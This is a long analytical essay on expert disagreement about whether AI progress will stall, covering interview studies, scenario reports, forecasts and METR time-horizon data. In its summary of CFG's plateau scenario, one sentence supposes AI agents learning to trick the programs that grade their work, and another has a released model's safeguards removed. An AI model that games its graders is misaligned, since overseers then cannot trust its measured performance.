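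The two sides agreed on a good deal. Twenty of the 25 ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Eleven named computing power as a possible limit, and five named data. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas for it, and many of them expected the ideas to be harder for AI. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce a paradigm-shifting idea, but expected AI to find much more efficient ways of training models within a year or two. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what happens after a point that both sides expected to reach.

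The interviews are better evidence of people's reasons than of how many people share them. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, of whom 20 (80%) ranked the risk that high. The share among all 182 could be anywhere from 11%, if everyone who didn't take part disagreed, to 97%, if they all agreed. Neither extreme is likely, but people who take an idea seriously are probably more willing to spend an hour discussing it. Ten of the 25 also came through recommendations and the team's own contacts from an AI safety training programme, although the interviewers did ask for names of people who might disagree.

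### Experience, access and selection

A former laboratory researcher attributed the divide largely to "first-person experience of how fast things have gone". People inside the companies remember what models could do two and four years earlier, and the mistaken arguments that progress was about to stall. This is real evidence, but like any record of failed predictions, it can't show where progress will level off.

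Daily use of the newest tools probably matters too, but it can't explain much of the gap by itself, because academics can buy nearly the same coding assistants.

Access to unreleased models may explain people's views better than money does. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only four expected a public release. If the gap between internal and public models widens, an outsider could judge the public evidence correctly and still be wrong about the frontier. METR's visit to Anthropic in 2026 is only one case, but it is the closest thing to an experiment on this. METR's staff found an acceleration in the internal data that they had not expected, and METR took no payment, so access is a more likely reason for their change of view than money.

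Researchers at frontier companies could hold different views from researchers elsewhere because of who chooses to join, even if the work itself changes nobody's mind. Participants at the laboratories told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave universities to join them. Suppose half of all AI researchers expect rapid progress. If 20% of believers but only 5% of doubters take jobs at frontier companies, believers will make up 80% of the companies' researchers and about 46% of researchers elsewhere.

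Sceptical participants pointed out that AI companies answer to investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. The financial stakes have grown since the interviews. In November 2026 the interviewer in CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers* noted that Anthropic's flotation had made many employees millionaires and even billionaires. But the interview questions did not cover shares or pay, so the study reports opinions about whether money influences people's views and does not test it. It would be useful to compare current researchers with those who have left. The four former researchers in this sample had mixed views, which might mean that people believe less once the companies stop paying them, or that doubters are more likely to leave.

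Academics are under pressure as well, and universities, like the companies, reward people for holding the local opinion. A doctoral student said that anyone who brought up an intelligence explosion at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said that scepticism is part of academic culture and that people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. At the companies, by contrast, leaders encourage staff to discuss an intelligence explosion.

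### Practitioners who did not foresee the pace

Distance from the leading companies may shape people's views even more than the type of employer does. *Spectrum of AI futures imaginaries by AI practitioners in Finland and Singapore* (Hautala and Heino, 2023) reports what 35 practitioners thought the best, worst and most likely futures would be. Twenty-six worked with AI as coders, founders, managers or academics, and nine were in university robotics. The interviews took place in person between autumn 2018 and summer 2019 and lasted 30 to 60 minutes each.

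Interviewees who imagined the most extreme disaster, with AI enslaving or destroying humanity, mostly expected things to turn out well, while those who worried about a few corporations owning the data and the power were more pessimistic about what was likely. The interviewees generally believed that AI would one day match human intelligence, but their estimates of how long this would take ranged from 15 to 300 years. After the release of ChatGPT, Hautala and Heino concluded that even these practitioners had not anticipated how fast AI would progress or how soon it would enter everyday life.

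They suggest two reasons. First, few people outside the leading companies know how far the technology has come, and these practitioners lacked the companies' data and took no part in their discussions. Second, people tend to judge AI by how closely it resembles a human being, so someone waiting for a humanlike mind can easily overlook a system that writes a passable essay without one.

Distance from the centre of the field probably made the surprise larger, but it can't be the whole cause. The study can't test this explanation, because nobody put the same questions to staff at OpenAI or Google in 2019. Some of the relevant information was also public, since OpenAI announced GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in February 2019, during the interviews. And people at the centre of the field were surprised too. When CBS News asked Yoshua Bengio whether his early goal of understanding intelligence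 and building intelligent machines had been achieved, he answered, "Beyond our expectations."

The practitioners were not wrong about everything either. Even their shortest estimate for human-level AI runs until about 2034, so it can't yet be judged. But they did not foresee that AI could become widely useful long before it resembled a person.

### Clients, spreadsheets and PowerPoint

Hautala and Ahlqvist (2022), in *Integrating futures imaginaries, expectations and anticipatory practices*, analysed interviews with 26 AI practitioners and observed 20 AI events to study what practitioners did about the hype around them. The interviewees' mix of jobs and countries exactly matches that of the 26 practitioners in the later paper, so the two papers probably draw on the same interviews and should count as one piece of evidence.

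Some practitioners were "riding the wave", putting "AI" on slides because funders and customers wanted to see it, while among themselves they called the product machine learning. One Finnish coder said it was AI only "in the PowerPoint". Others, or sometimes the same people at other times, told customers that a few simple rules would solve their problem better. An enthusiastic sales pitch is therefore poor evidence of what the person making it believes.

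Their doubts came largely from client projects. A customer would promise a large collection of data and send a spreadsheet with 200 lines. In another case the data was on a USB stick in a drawer in another country, and someone had to fetch it. One coder spent 80 to 90% of their time examining and cleaning data. A manager in Singapore complained of customers who think "you sprinkle AI on a problem and it gets solved".

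Despite these experiences, all but one of the interviewees still believed that AI would reach human-level intelligence. They seem to have learned from difficult projects that adoption is slow, which is the realist's view, without becoming convinced that the technology would stop improving. The evidence is weak, because Hautala and Ahlqvist did not compare people whose projects had failed with those whose projects had succeeded. It is also old. A company no longer has to train a model on its own 200 lines of data before it can use one, though it may still have to track down the data it needs.

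### Promises that attract money

Sociologists of expectations study how statements about a technology's future can help bring it about. In their account, a promise persuades investors or governments to pay for research. The money brings in people and equipment, some of the work succeeds, and the success makes the next promise more credible.

Hautala and Ahlqvist trace part of how these views formed. The national AI strategies of Finland and Singapore compared AI to electricity and warned that those who failed to adapt would be left behind. Practitioners heard the comparison repeated at events, customers arrived convinced they needed AI, and companies relabelled their products to meet the demand.

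In 40 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with people in the United States, Germany and China, interviewees in all three countries described AI as a race that their own country might lose. That fear, like hope, helps industry argue for funding and favourable regulation. Otherwise, the interviewees imagined rather different futures. Germans stressed European rules and cooperation. Chinese interviewees saw AI as a remedy for social problems, but some complained that investors wanted quick returns and that the country depended on foreign chips. American academics, campaigners and company researchers tended to call AI a tool, while the companies promoted it as the key technology of the future. Some of the contrast between countries may come from who was free to talk, because the interviewers spoke to no journalists or campaigners in China. The questions were about what people want from AI and how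 they talk about it, so the answers can't show how many expect progress to stall.

Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that warnings of disaster may attract money too. He says people who warned of imminent AGI made the AI companies "far more powerful than they deserve to be" by lending support to promises the companies have yet to keep. He may be right about the effect on investors, but that doesn't affect whether the warnings are accurate.

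The theory explains AI funding well. Developers raise money by forecasting better models, spend much of it on computing power, and then build better models. The theory does not explain why the spending produces better models. Investors and governments also put billions into AI in the 1980s, but expert systems stayed brittle. Developers can deliver what they forecast only if their method improves as they spend more on it, and accelerationists and sceptics disagree about whether it will continue to do so.

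### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that people's confidence in the accuracy of nuclear missiles varied with their distance from the technical work. The people who worked on guidance systems knew the systems' weak points and were fairly uncertain about their accuracy. Those who relied on or promoted the missiles without building them were the most confident. Outsiders, especially supporters of a rival technology, were the most doubtful. Plotted against distance from the work, uncertainty falls and then rises again, and MacKenzie called the dip the "certainty trough".

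Hautala and Ahlqvist found that coders in Finland and Singapore were less certain about the technology than the managers and founders who applied it, which fits the near side of the certainty trough. But in the 2025 interviews, the researchers closest to the models were the most confident that they could see the way ahead, and academics further from the models were more doubtful.

Perhaps the two sets of interviews measured different things. A coder can doubt that a current product will work for a client and still feel sure where the field is heading. Frontier researchers are also hard to place on the curve. Each of them builds a small part of a model, relies on what colleagues say about the rest, and uses the finished model all day, so they may resemble MacKenzie's confident users as much as his cautious builders. But if analysts can assign people to either position after hearing their answers,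 the theory will fit any result. A proper test would put the same question about the same model to the engineers who trained it, the staff who sell it and academics who work on something else.

### People who changed their minds

Changes of mind help to show which evidence people find persuasive. According to Fortune (2023), Geoffrey Hinton said at a conference in May 2023 that he had recently changed his mind about how well the systems he had spent his life studying could reason. He had come to think they were more capable and more dangerous.

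François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize, moved in the same direction in December 2024. He had designed a test called ARC-AGI to expose what language models couldn't do. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Memorised knowledge helps little, and GPT-4o solved only about 5% of the puzzles. OpenAI's o3 then scored about 76% within the contest's cost limit and about 88% with far more computing power. Chollet called this a surprising and important advance, but said o3 was not AGI because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

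In 2024, François Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprinted the remark in October 2026 as a criticism of the industry's enthusiasm for language models. Readers of that article could easily mistake the remark for his verdict on models that did not exist when he made it.

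After GPT-5 disappointed many users, some people came to expect slower progress. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces interviews, published by MIT Technology Review in December 2025, with 20 people who study or campaign for AI safety and governance. Most of them thought dangerous systems were slightly further off than they had believed a year before, but they did not conclude that progress was ending. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, drew a much stronger conclusion from the same months, declaring that the "Doomer narratives were wrong".

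Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described a much larger shift over a longer period. Many in the field used to think AGI was many decades away, and most now expect it in somewhere between a few years and twenty. Whether experts have become more or less bullish therefore depends on the starting year. During the small retreat of late 2025, some people were probably lengthening their estimates just as Anthropic's progress was speeding up. METR later found that this acceleration began in about October of that year, but outsiders could not have seen it at the time.

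### Bengio on hitting a wall

Bengio has given one of the clearest statements that progress could stall. In the Guardian article *We could hit a wall* (January 2026), he spoke of "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", meaning an unforeseen difficulty that researchers cannot quickly solve. He said this could cause a financial crash, because many of those investing trillions expect advances to continue at about the current pace. But he called stalling "a minority scenario" and thought continued progress more likely. Landymore's article about the possibility had a headline about AI speeding towards a sudden wall, and gave Bengio's judgment of the odds only near the end.

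A month later, Bengio questioned whether a single threshold called AGI made sense. Das's *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills* reports him saying that models could remain very good at some complex tasks and bad at simple ones, and that such models could be dangerous without ever matching people at every task. If he is right, progress could also stop in one ability while continuing in another, and people who watch different abilities would disagree about whether AI had stalled.

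By November he was saying that some people were "in denial" about how rapid progress had been. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he had become more optimistic about safety than he was three years earlier, when he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how anyone could make advanced AI safe. Someone can therefore grow more hopeful about safety without expecting AI progress to slow down.

### Explaining a belief and refuting it

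None of the causes above shows that a belief is false. A researcher with shares in her employer may be right that progress will speed up, and a professor who fears ridicule may be right that it won't. But knowing the cause helps a listener decide how much weight to give a statement.

Suppose 95% of company researchers would say the path to automated AI research was clear if it was, and 70% would say so even if it wasn't. Hearing one of them say it multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, which moves an undecided listener from 50% to 58%. If the figures for academics are 60% and 20%, the same statement from an academic triples the odds and moves the listener to 75%. Doubt is stronger evidence when it comes from a company researcher. A company researcher who sees no clear path moves the listener down to 14%, while an academic who sees none moves the listener only to 33%.

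These percentages are invented, but they show why people who disagree with those around them deserve particular attention. Field and colleagues met a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, and a laboratory researcher who thought data might limit AI self-improvement. Bengio is a less clear case. He wants AI development to slow down and so has reason to hope that progress will stall, yet he thinks a stall unlikely. But a campaigner also has reason to make the danger sound close.

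The calculations also assume that each witness judges independently. Participants in the 2025 interviews generally reported that their colleagues thought much as they did, and researchers at the same company see the same internal results and discuss them with each other. Multiplying the odds once for each researcher would count the same evidence several times.

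## How foresight experts and forecasters reach their estimates

Foresight experts and forecasters study the future for a living, whereas researchers and founders mostly form their views of AI's future in the course of other work. They use two methods. In scenario work, a team describes several internally consistent futures so that a government or company can check whether its plans would work in all of them. In forecasting, people assign probabilities to events defined precisely enough that someone can later tell whether they happened.

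A ministry needs a scenario to check whether its retraining budget would make sense if AI progress stalled, while an investor deciding how much to bet on a stall needs a probability. Readers easily confuse scenarios with probability estimates because both come with dates. A team that includes a stall among its scenarios is claiming only that a stall could happen.

### The OECD's four futures

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* for the OECD, which advises governments on economic policy. The report describes four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Using information available up to October 2025, they reviewed the literature, interviewed nine technical experts and extrapolated measured trends. An OECD expert group commented on the result. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) then included the scenarios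 in the International AI Safety Report.

In the stall scenario, the best AI systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They quickly do jobs that would take a person hours, but they still make things up, need detailed instructions and lose track of longer tasks. Firms keep adopting them. The historical parallel is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag rises steeply near the sound barrier. The parallel for the slowdown scenario is antibiotics. Chemists discovered many from the 1940s to the 1960s, but few once they had found the easy ones.

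Hobbs and colleagues also give each scenario a number, the length of software task that AI completes half the time. They start from 137 minutes. In the stall, that length doubles once more and then stops, at a little over 4 hours. In the slowdown, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, which leads to about 2 days by mid-2030. If progress continues, the length doubles every seven months for about 56 months:

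137 minutes × 2^(56/7) ≈ 35,000 minutes ≈ 24 days.

The 24 days are full 24-hour days. In working time, 35,000 minutes is about three and a half months, so the scenario is more dramatic than "24 days" sounds.

The stall scenario was out of date almost as soon as it was published. The paper came out in February 2026, the same month as Claude Opus 4.6, whose 12-hour horizon was nearly three times the scenario's maximum for 2030. Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, was less than two doublings from the slowdown scenario's 2030 level. AI could still stall at a higher level, and Hobbs and colleagues mention a rapid advance to 2027 followed by a plateau. But an official who uses the stall scenario as written is preparing for models weaker than those already on sale.

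In the accelerating scenario, Hobbs and colleagues assume that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, a figure they call "relatively arbitrary". Nobody has measured it, and the forecast depends heavily on it. AI would match people in most mental work in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time, but not until 2034 if it took 3% less.

The nine experts expected performance in 2030 to fall within the slowing and continuing scenarios, though some also thought a halt plausible. Hobbs and colleagues argue against a halt on the grounds that researchers will probably find some new algorithms by 2030, and that even disappointing returns from larger models would bring some improvement. Those are good reasons to think a slowdown more likely than a complete stall. But Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities, so "plausible" could mean a 2% chance or a 40% chance.

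The nine interviews are also not fully independent of the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, one of the nine interviewees, chaired the report, and six of the others were senior advisers to it. The report's use of the scenarios therefore adds little independent support.

The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* covers a narrower range. In its five scenarios, AI progress has either slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. Progress slows rather than stalls in the mildest scenario, "Slow Burn", so the set includes no stall for British officials to plan for.

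### Sorting 512 possible worlds

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, built its scenarios more mechanically. It began with 25 factors that could shape AI's course and kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times as fast. The nine questions have 512 (2⁹) possible sets of answers. The team discarded sets that it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. Twenty experts from universities, civil society and government commented on drafts, and CFG excluded people with direct ties to industry.

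CFG dropped worlds in which powerful, freely downloadable models do no great harm as irrelevant, because misuse matters more to policymakers, however likely it is. This is a sensible way to design a planning tool, but it means that readers can't infer probabilities from the number of scenarios. For example, a plateau is one of CFG's five core scenarios, but that doesn't mean it has a 20% chance. The team considered attaching likelihoods and decided against it.

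In the plateau scenario in CFG's *The future of AI*, developers have used up the good text on the internet and find artificial data expensive and ineffective. They train agents with programs that grade the agents' work, but the agents learn to trick the graders. Firms need years to fit AI into complicated processes, and a trade war and a weakening economy frighten investors. In 2027 the leading company stakes everything on one last training run, using five times as much computing power as any public model.

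The plateau scenario then splits into two endings, only one of which is a plateau. In "A bright winter", the run brings only modest gains, AI shares plunge and start-ups fold. Tens of millions of people still keep using coding assistants and digital companions, and by 2029 AI has become an ordinary tool. In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds. A rival releases a comparable model for anyone to download, a research collective removes its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

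A detailed story is easier to imagine than a bare claim, but it is less likely to come true because more things have to happen. CFG lists four baseline assumptions. If each had a 50% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all four holding would be about 6% (0.5⁴). They are not independent, since investors would leave partly because the models had disappointed, but all four together still can't be likelier than the least likely one. A stall could also happen in other ways, so it may be plausible even if this particular story is far-fetched.

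CFG finished the text in April 2025, and its timetable has already proved wrong. The story has capabilities levelling off by late 2026, but METR judged in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

Few people do this kind of work, and they talk to one another. Hobbs and Docherty, who wrote the OECD paper, contributed to CFG's project as individuals, and CFG's experts also included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. When several such projects include both a plateau and an explosion, they agree partly because of shared conversations.

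### Three projections with percentages

The appliedAI Institute in Germany does attach numbers. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, in its version of August 2026, gives three projections for the following 36 months:

- Plateau (5%): capabilities improve only marginally, and most change comes from wider use of existing models.
- Continued pace (50%): models improve about as fast as in recent years.
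- Accelerated pace (45%): gains compound as AI contributes to AI research.

It reaches these figures by tracking four "drivers": new model architectures, agent reliability, research automation, and robotics. For each driver it lists signals, such as test scores or shipments of humanoid robots, and judges which projection they support. An AI system gathers and interprets the signals, and the institute's staff review the result. The institute publishes no formula for turning the signals into percentages, so the last step is a judgment.

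None of the three projections clearly covers a slowdown. The institute holds that one of them will describe events most closely, so progress at a quarter of the recent pace would presumably count as a plateau. The 5% would then cover severe slowdowns as well as true stalls, which makes it a bolder claim than it first appears. It would also refer to a different event from the OECD's stall, so the two are not directly comparable.

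The institute briefly justifies the 5% estimate by saying that all four drivers show strong progress, investment exceeds $600 billion in 2026, and efficiency gains alone would still improve models. It adds that "no serious AI researcher predicts stagnation". That may be true of outright predictions, but some of the OECD's experts thought a halt plausible, and Bengio has called hitting a wall a clear possibility. A probability estimate should account for the outcomes such experts consider possible, as well as those they expect.

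Some of the institute's signals are weak. In August 2026 it still described SWE-bench Verified as a gold standard, six months after OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on it. The institute also counts the test as evidence under two drivers, agents and automated research. It would raise its estimate of acceleration if scores on this and two other tests passed 90%, although OpenAI's audit suggests that a model could hardly score above 84% on SWE-bench Verified without having seen some of the answers. One of the institute's signs of a plateau was a best score stuck below 50% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, but by its own count the best score had already reached 84.6%.

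The institute's advice does not depend heavily on the exact percentages. Of its 33 recommended measures, it labels 20 "no regret", meaning that they make sense whichever projection comes true. Eight more suit both faster projections, and only five are for acceleration alone. A government that followed the list would do nearly the same things if the chance of a plateau were 15% instead of 5%. This is the strength of scenario work, and it means that officials need the exact figure less than shareholders do.

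### Seasons and patchworks for sale

Gartner, which sells research and advice to executives, wrote *The AI Seasons Are Changing. Is Your Strategy?* (2026) for them. The report sorts the years to 2036 into four seasons, based on the returns from AI and the sentiment towards it. In spring, people are hopeful but returns are elusive. Summer has high returns and goodwill, fall has high returns without goodwill, and winter has neither. Gartner considers a move from spring to fall the most probable next step but doesn't give a probability.

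Neither variable measures what models can do. Innovation continues in Gartner's "AI fall" scenario and slows in its winter scenario. Gartner favours the fall scenario, so it is forecasting continued progress with dissatisfied customers. People who cite "AI fall" as a prediction that the technology will falter have misread it.

Gartner also offers little reason to expect the rise in returns that a move from spring to fall requires. The move also requires sentiment to worsen, and Gartner says that sentiment is becoming more negative and power more concentrated. But if sentiment worsens while returns stay elusive, the result under Gartner's own scheme is winter. Local opposition to data centres, which Gartner lists as a sign of winter, was on many ballots in the American midterms that November.

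Kairos Future, a Swedish consultancy, used no formal method for *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better?*, in which its staff respond to the article Cal Newport wrote after GPT-5 disappointed many users. They call language models brilliant mimics without real understanding, and they expect "a patchwork of domain breakthroughs", productivity gains and gradual change in how people work, but no direct path to AGI. They are most hopeful about specialised tools, such as those for architectural design or traffic modelling.

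The piece accepts that progress had plateaued since GPT-4, a claim that newer models have disproved. The patchwork has proved a more accurate description, at least of work outside the laboratories. But it includes no dates or probabilities, so almost any future short of an explosion would fit it.

Both firms earn money by helping clients prepare. Gartner has recommendations for every scenario, and Kairos Future places the truth between the extremes and offers to guide organisations "between hype and reality". Either could still be right, but this business model means that neither would lose much if its forecast failed, whereas a forecaster with a public score would.

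### The questions forecasters ask

Forecasters have to specify the event they are predicting, and four groups supply most of the dates that people quote. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts and also asks superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on many subjects. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives its latest dates. AI Impacts, a research project, surveys academics, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes its staff's own estimates, most recently in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

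| Forecast | What has to happen | Who answered | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Expert panel; superforecasters | 2050; 2047 (if it happens before 2100) |
| AI Impacts, autumn 2023 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2,778 AI researchers | 2047 (if science meets no major disruption) |
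| Metaculus, July 2026, "weakly general AI" | One system passes several set tests, including a conversation test and an old Atari game | About 1,800 forecasters | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026, "first general AI system" | One system passes harder tests, including the assembly of a model car | About 1,900 forecasters | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | An AI company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming | Kokotajlo; Lifland | Mid-2028; mid-2030 |

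None of these questions is about a stall, so a late AGI date is weak evidence that someone expects progress to stop. A person who expects AGI in 2050 may expect steady progress until then, or a burst followed by a long pause.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked more directly about the pace of progress in *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the first results from its panel. Experts estimated how likely each of three descriptions was to best match the world at the end of 2030. On average, they gave 28% to slow progress, in which AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform much, and 23% to rapid progress. The slow scenario still includes better models than those of 2025, so the 28% is not the chance of a stall either.

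Bengio and colleagues report a pilot study on whether AI progress will accelerate. Participants estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18% when they were asked to assume that AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Much of their doubt was therefore about whether AI would become that good at research, though even with that assumption they thought a threefold speed-up unlikely.

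### Why the dates differ by decades

The conditions in the last column of the table change what the dates mean. The expert panel's 2050 is often quoted as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. But the panel answered two questions. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The year 2050 is the midpoint only if that happens. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly

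0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40.

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.50/0.80), which the panel puts some time after 2050. This calculation is approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people, but it is still a better reading than "50% by 2050".

Definitions matter even more. The Forecasting Research Institute requires success in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, so one profession that is hard to automate could delay the date by years after AI had transformed the others. The AI Futures Project asks about programming at one kind of company, where AI is already strongest. The same person could answer 2050 to the first question and 2029 to the second without contradiction. Robotics probably explains much of the four-year gap between Metaculus's two dates. No system had officially qualified as "weakly general"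 by July 2026, partly because a single system must pass every test on the list.

The wording of a question can sometimes shift estimates by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do every *occupation* that way. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second event should not come later than the first. Yet the median answer was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. A 69-year gap between nearly equivalent questions suggests that many respondents had no settled date beforehand and based their answer on what the word "task" or "occupation" brought to mind.

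The dates are also unstable. In the 2022 edition of the same survey the medians were 2060 and 2164, so they moved 13 and 48 years earlier in a single year, during which ChatGPT was released. The researchers answered three years ago, so their 2047 median is weak evidence of what they would answer now.

The estimates also depend on who gives them. About 15% of the academics whom AI Impacts contacted took part. Metaculus attracts people who enjoy forecasting and follow AI closely. The AI Futures staff, who published a famous scenario of rapid progress, may have come together because they already expected it. Superforecasters have the best general record, but they earned it largely on political and economic questions, where it is usually wise to assume that little will change, and that assumption has hurt their forecasts on AI.

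### Forecasts that have come due

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI scores on standard tests a year ahead. He reported the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). The forecasters expected the best model to score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by mid-2022, but it scored 50%. They expected 57% on a broad test of academic knowledge, and the result was 67.5%.

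The Forecasting Research Institute had a similar result in a 2022 tournament, which asked when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters put the chance by 2025 at 2.3% and AI specialists at 8.6%, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). AI reached that level in July 2025. Both groups did badly, though the specialists' estimate was nearly four times the superforecasters'. In 2026 the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its newer panel was also substantially underestimating progress.

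These errors all underestimate progress, which is a good reason to expect test scores to rise faster than a typical expert thinks. They are a weaker reason to expect AGI sooner, because a test score can jump when developers focus on that test, while "every occupation" includes work that nobody has turned into a test.

Forecasters who expect rapid progress have instead overestimated it. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year, but the best score that summer was about 75%. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own forecast and found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule.

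A grade of 65% is consistent with the *AI 2027* scenario happening later than predicted. In the scenario, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that would take about 35 months (23/0.65) and happen in March 2028. Two months after the grading, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They and their colleague Halstead now estimate that time horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months. By the autumn, Zvi Mowshowitz calculated that AI research was several months ahead of the scenario.

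The same scenario looked too fast in February and too slow by the autumn. This is partly because Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project measured different things. But the forecasters' dates also moved by a year and a half in one quarter, so their medians need wide margins of error. The project still deserves some credit for grading itself in public. None of the scenario teams has done this yet, and most would find it hard without probabilities.

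### What a 5% chance of a plateau rests on

Forecasters usually begin with a base rate, the frequency of an event in similar cases. An insurer, for example, can estimate the risk of a house fire from the share of houses that have burned in the past. Forecasters have no comparable set of cases for a stall in frontier AI progress, because there is only one history of frontier AI development to study.

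Laplace's rule of succession is a common substitute. If something has continued for n years without a break, and one knows nothing else, the rule puts the chance that it will continue for m more at

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

Modern deep learning took off in 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Counting from then gives 14 years of progress and a 15/18, or 83%, chance of three more, which leaves a 17% chance of a stall. Starting the count in 2019, with the first models in METR's series, raises the chance of a stall to 27%. Another method is to count two AI winters in the 70 years since the field began, which gives about 3% a year, or 8% over three years, although research continued through both winters.

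All three figures are above 5%, and they differ only because they rest on different choices of what to count and from when. They leave out all current evidence, so it is reasonable to adjust them. Lowering 17% to 5% requires evidence about four times as likely to appear without a coming plateau as with one. Record investment, rising scores and METR's findings at Anthropic might be strong enough. They might also fall short, because a field usually looks healthy shortly before it levels off, as passenger aircraft did in the 1950s, when they were still getting faster.

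The 5% is therefore a considered opinion expressed as a number. Someone who said 3% or 15% could defend that estimate about as well, while 50% would need an argument that the limits are close. The outcome won't show who was right, since 5% and 15% will both look reasonable if no plateau comes by August 2029. Telling them apart would take dozens of similar forecasts.

The appliedAI Institute could make its estimate more useful by stating what would count as a plateau. It could, for example, define one as a rise of less than ten points in the best score on Epoch's index over the 36 months, compared with about 50 points at the recent pace. Other forecasters could then estimate the probability of the same event. At present, the OECD's stall, the expert panel's slow progress and the institute's plateau are three different events, so opinions about them cannot be averaged.

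## Has measured progress slowed?

A forecast of a plateau can be tested only if people agree beforehand which measure should stop rising. The rise in the broadest candidate, the Epoch Capabilities Index, had not slowed by November 2026. The best-known measure, METR's time horizon, has been little use here since the spring because METR has too few tasks hard enough for the strongest models. The sceptics' best figures come from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI completes much shorter pieces of real work on its own than the tests suggest.

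### METR's series from GPT-4 to Mythos

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the times skilled professionals took to complete the task.

METR (2026) published the first three values below in January. The others come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data file on 6 October.

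| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 8.5–55.1 hours |

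The horizon grew about 300-fold in 37 months, doubling every four and a half months, and the newest values have not fallen behind that pace. But the intervals are very wide. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Even if the value for Claude Opus 4.5 is exact, the doubling time from that model to Mythos Preview could be anywhere from nearly six months, if Mythos Preview's true horizon is at the bottom of its interval, to less than six weeks, if it is at the top.

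The estimates for older models are noisy too. A forum post, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out fifteen months later and was obviously more capable. METR's series can therefore show a trend over several years, but not whether progress slowed last quarter.

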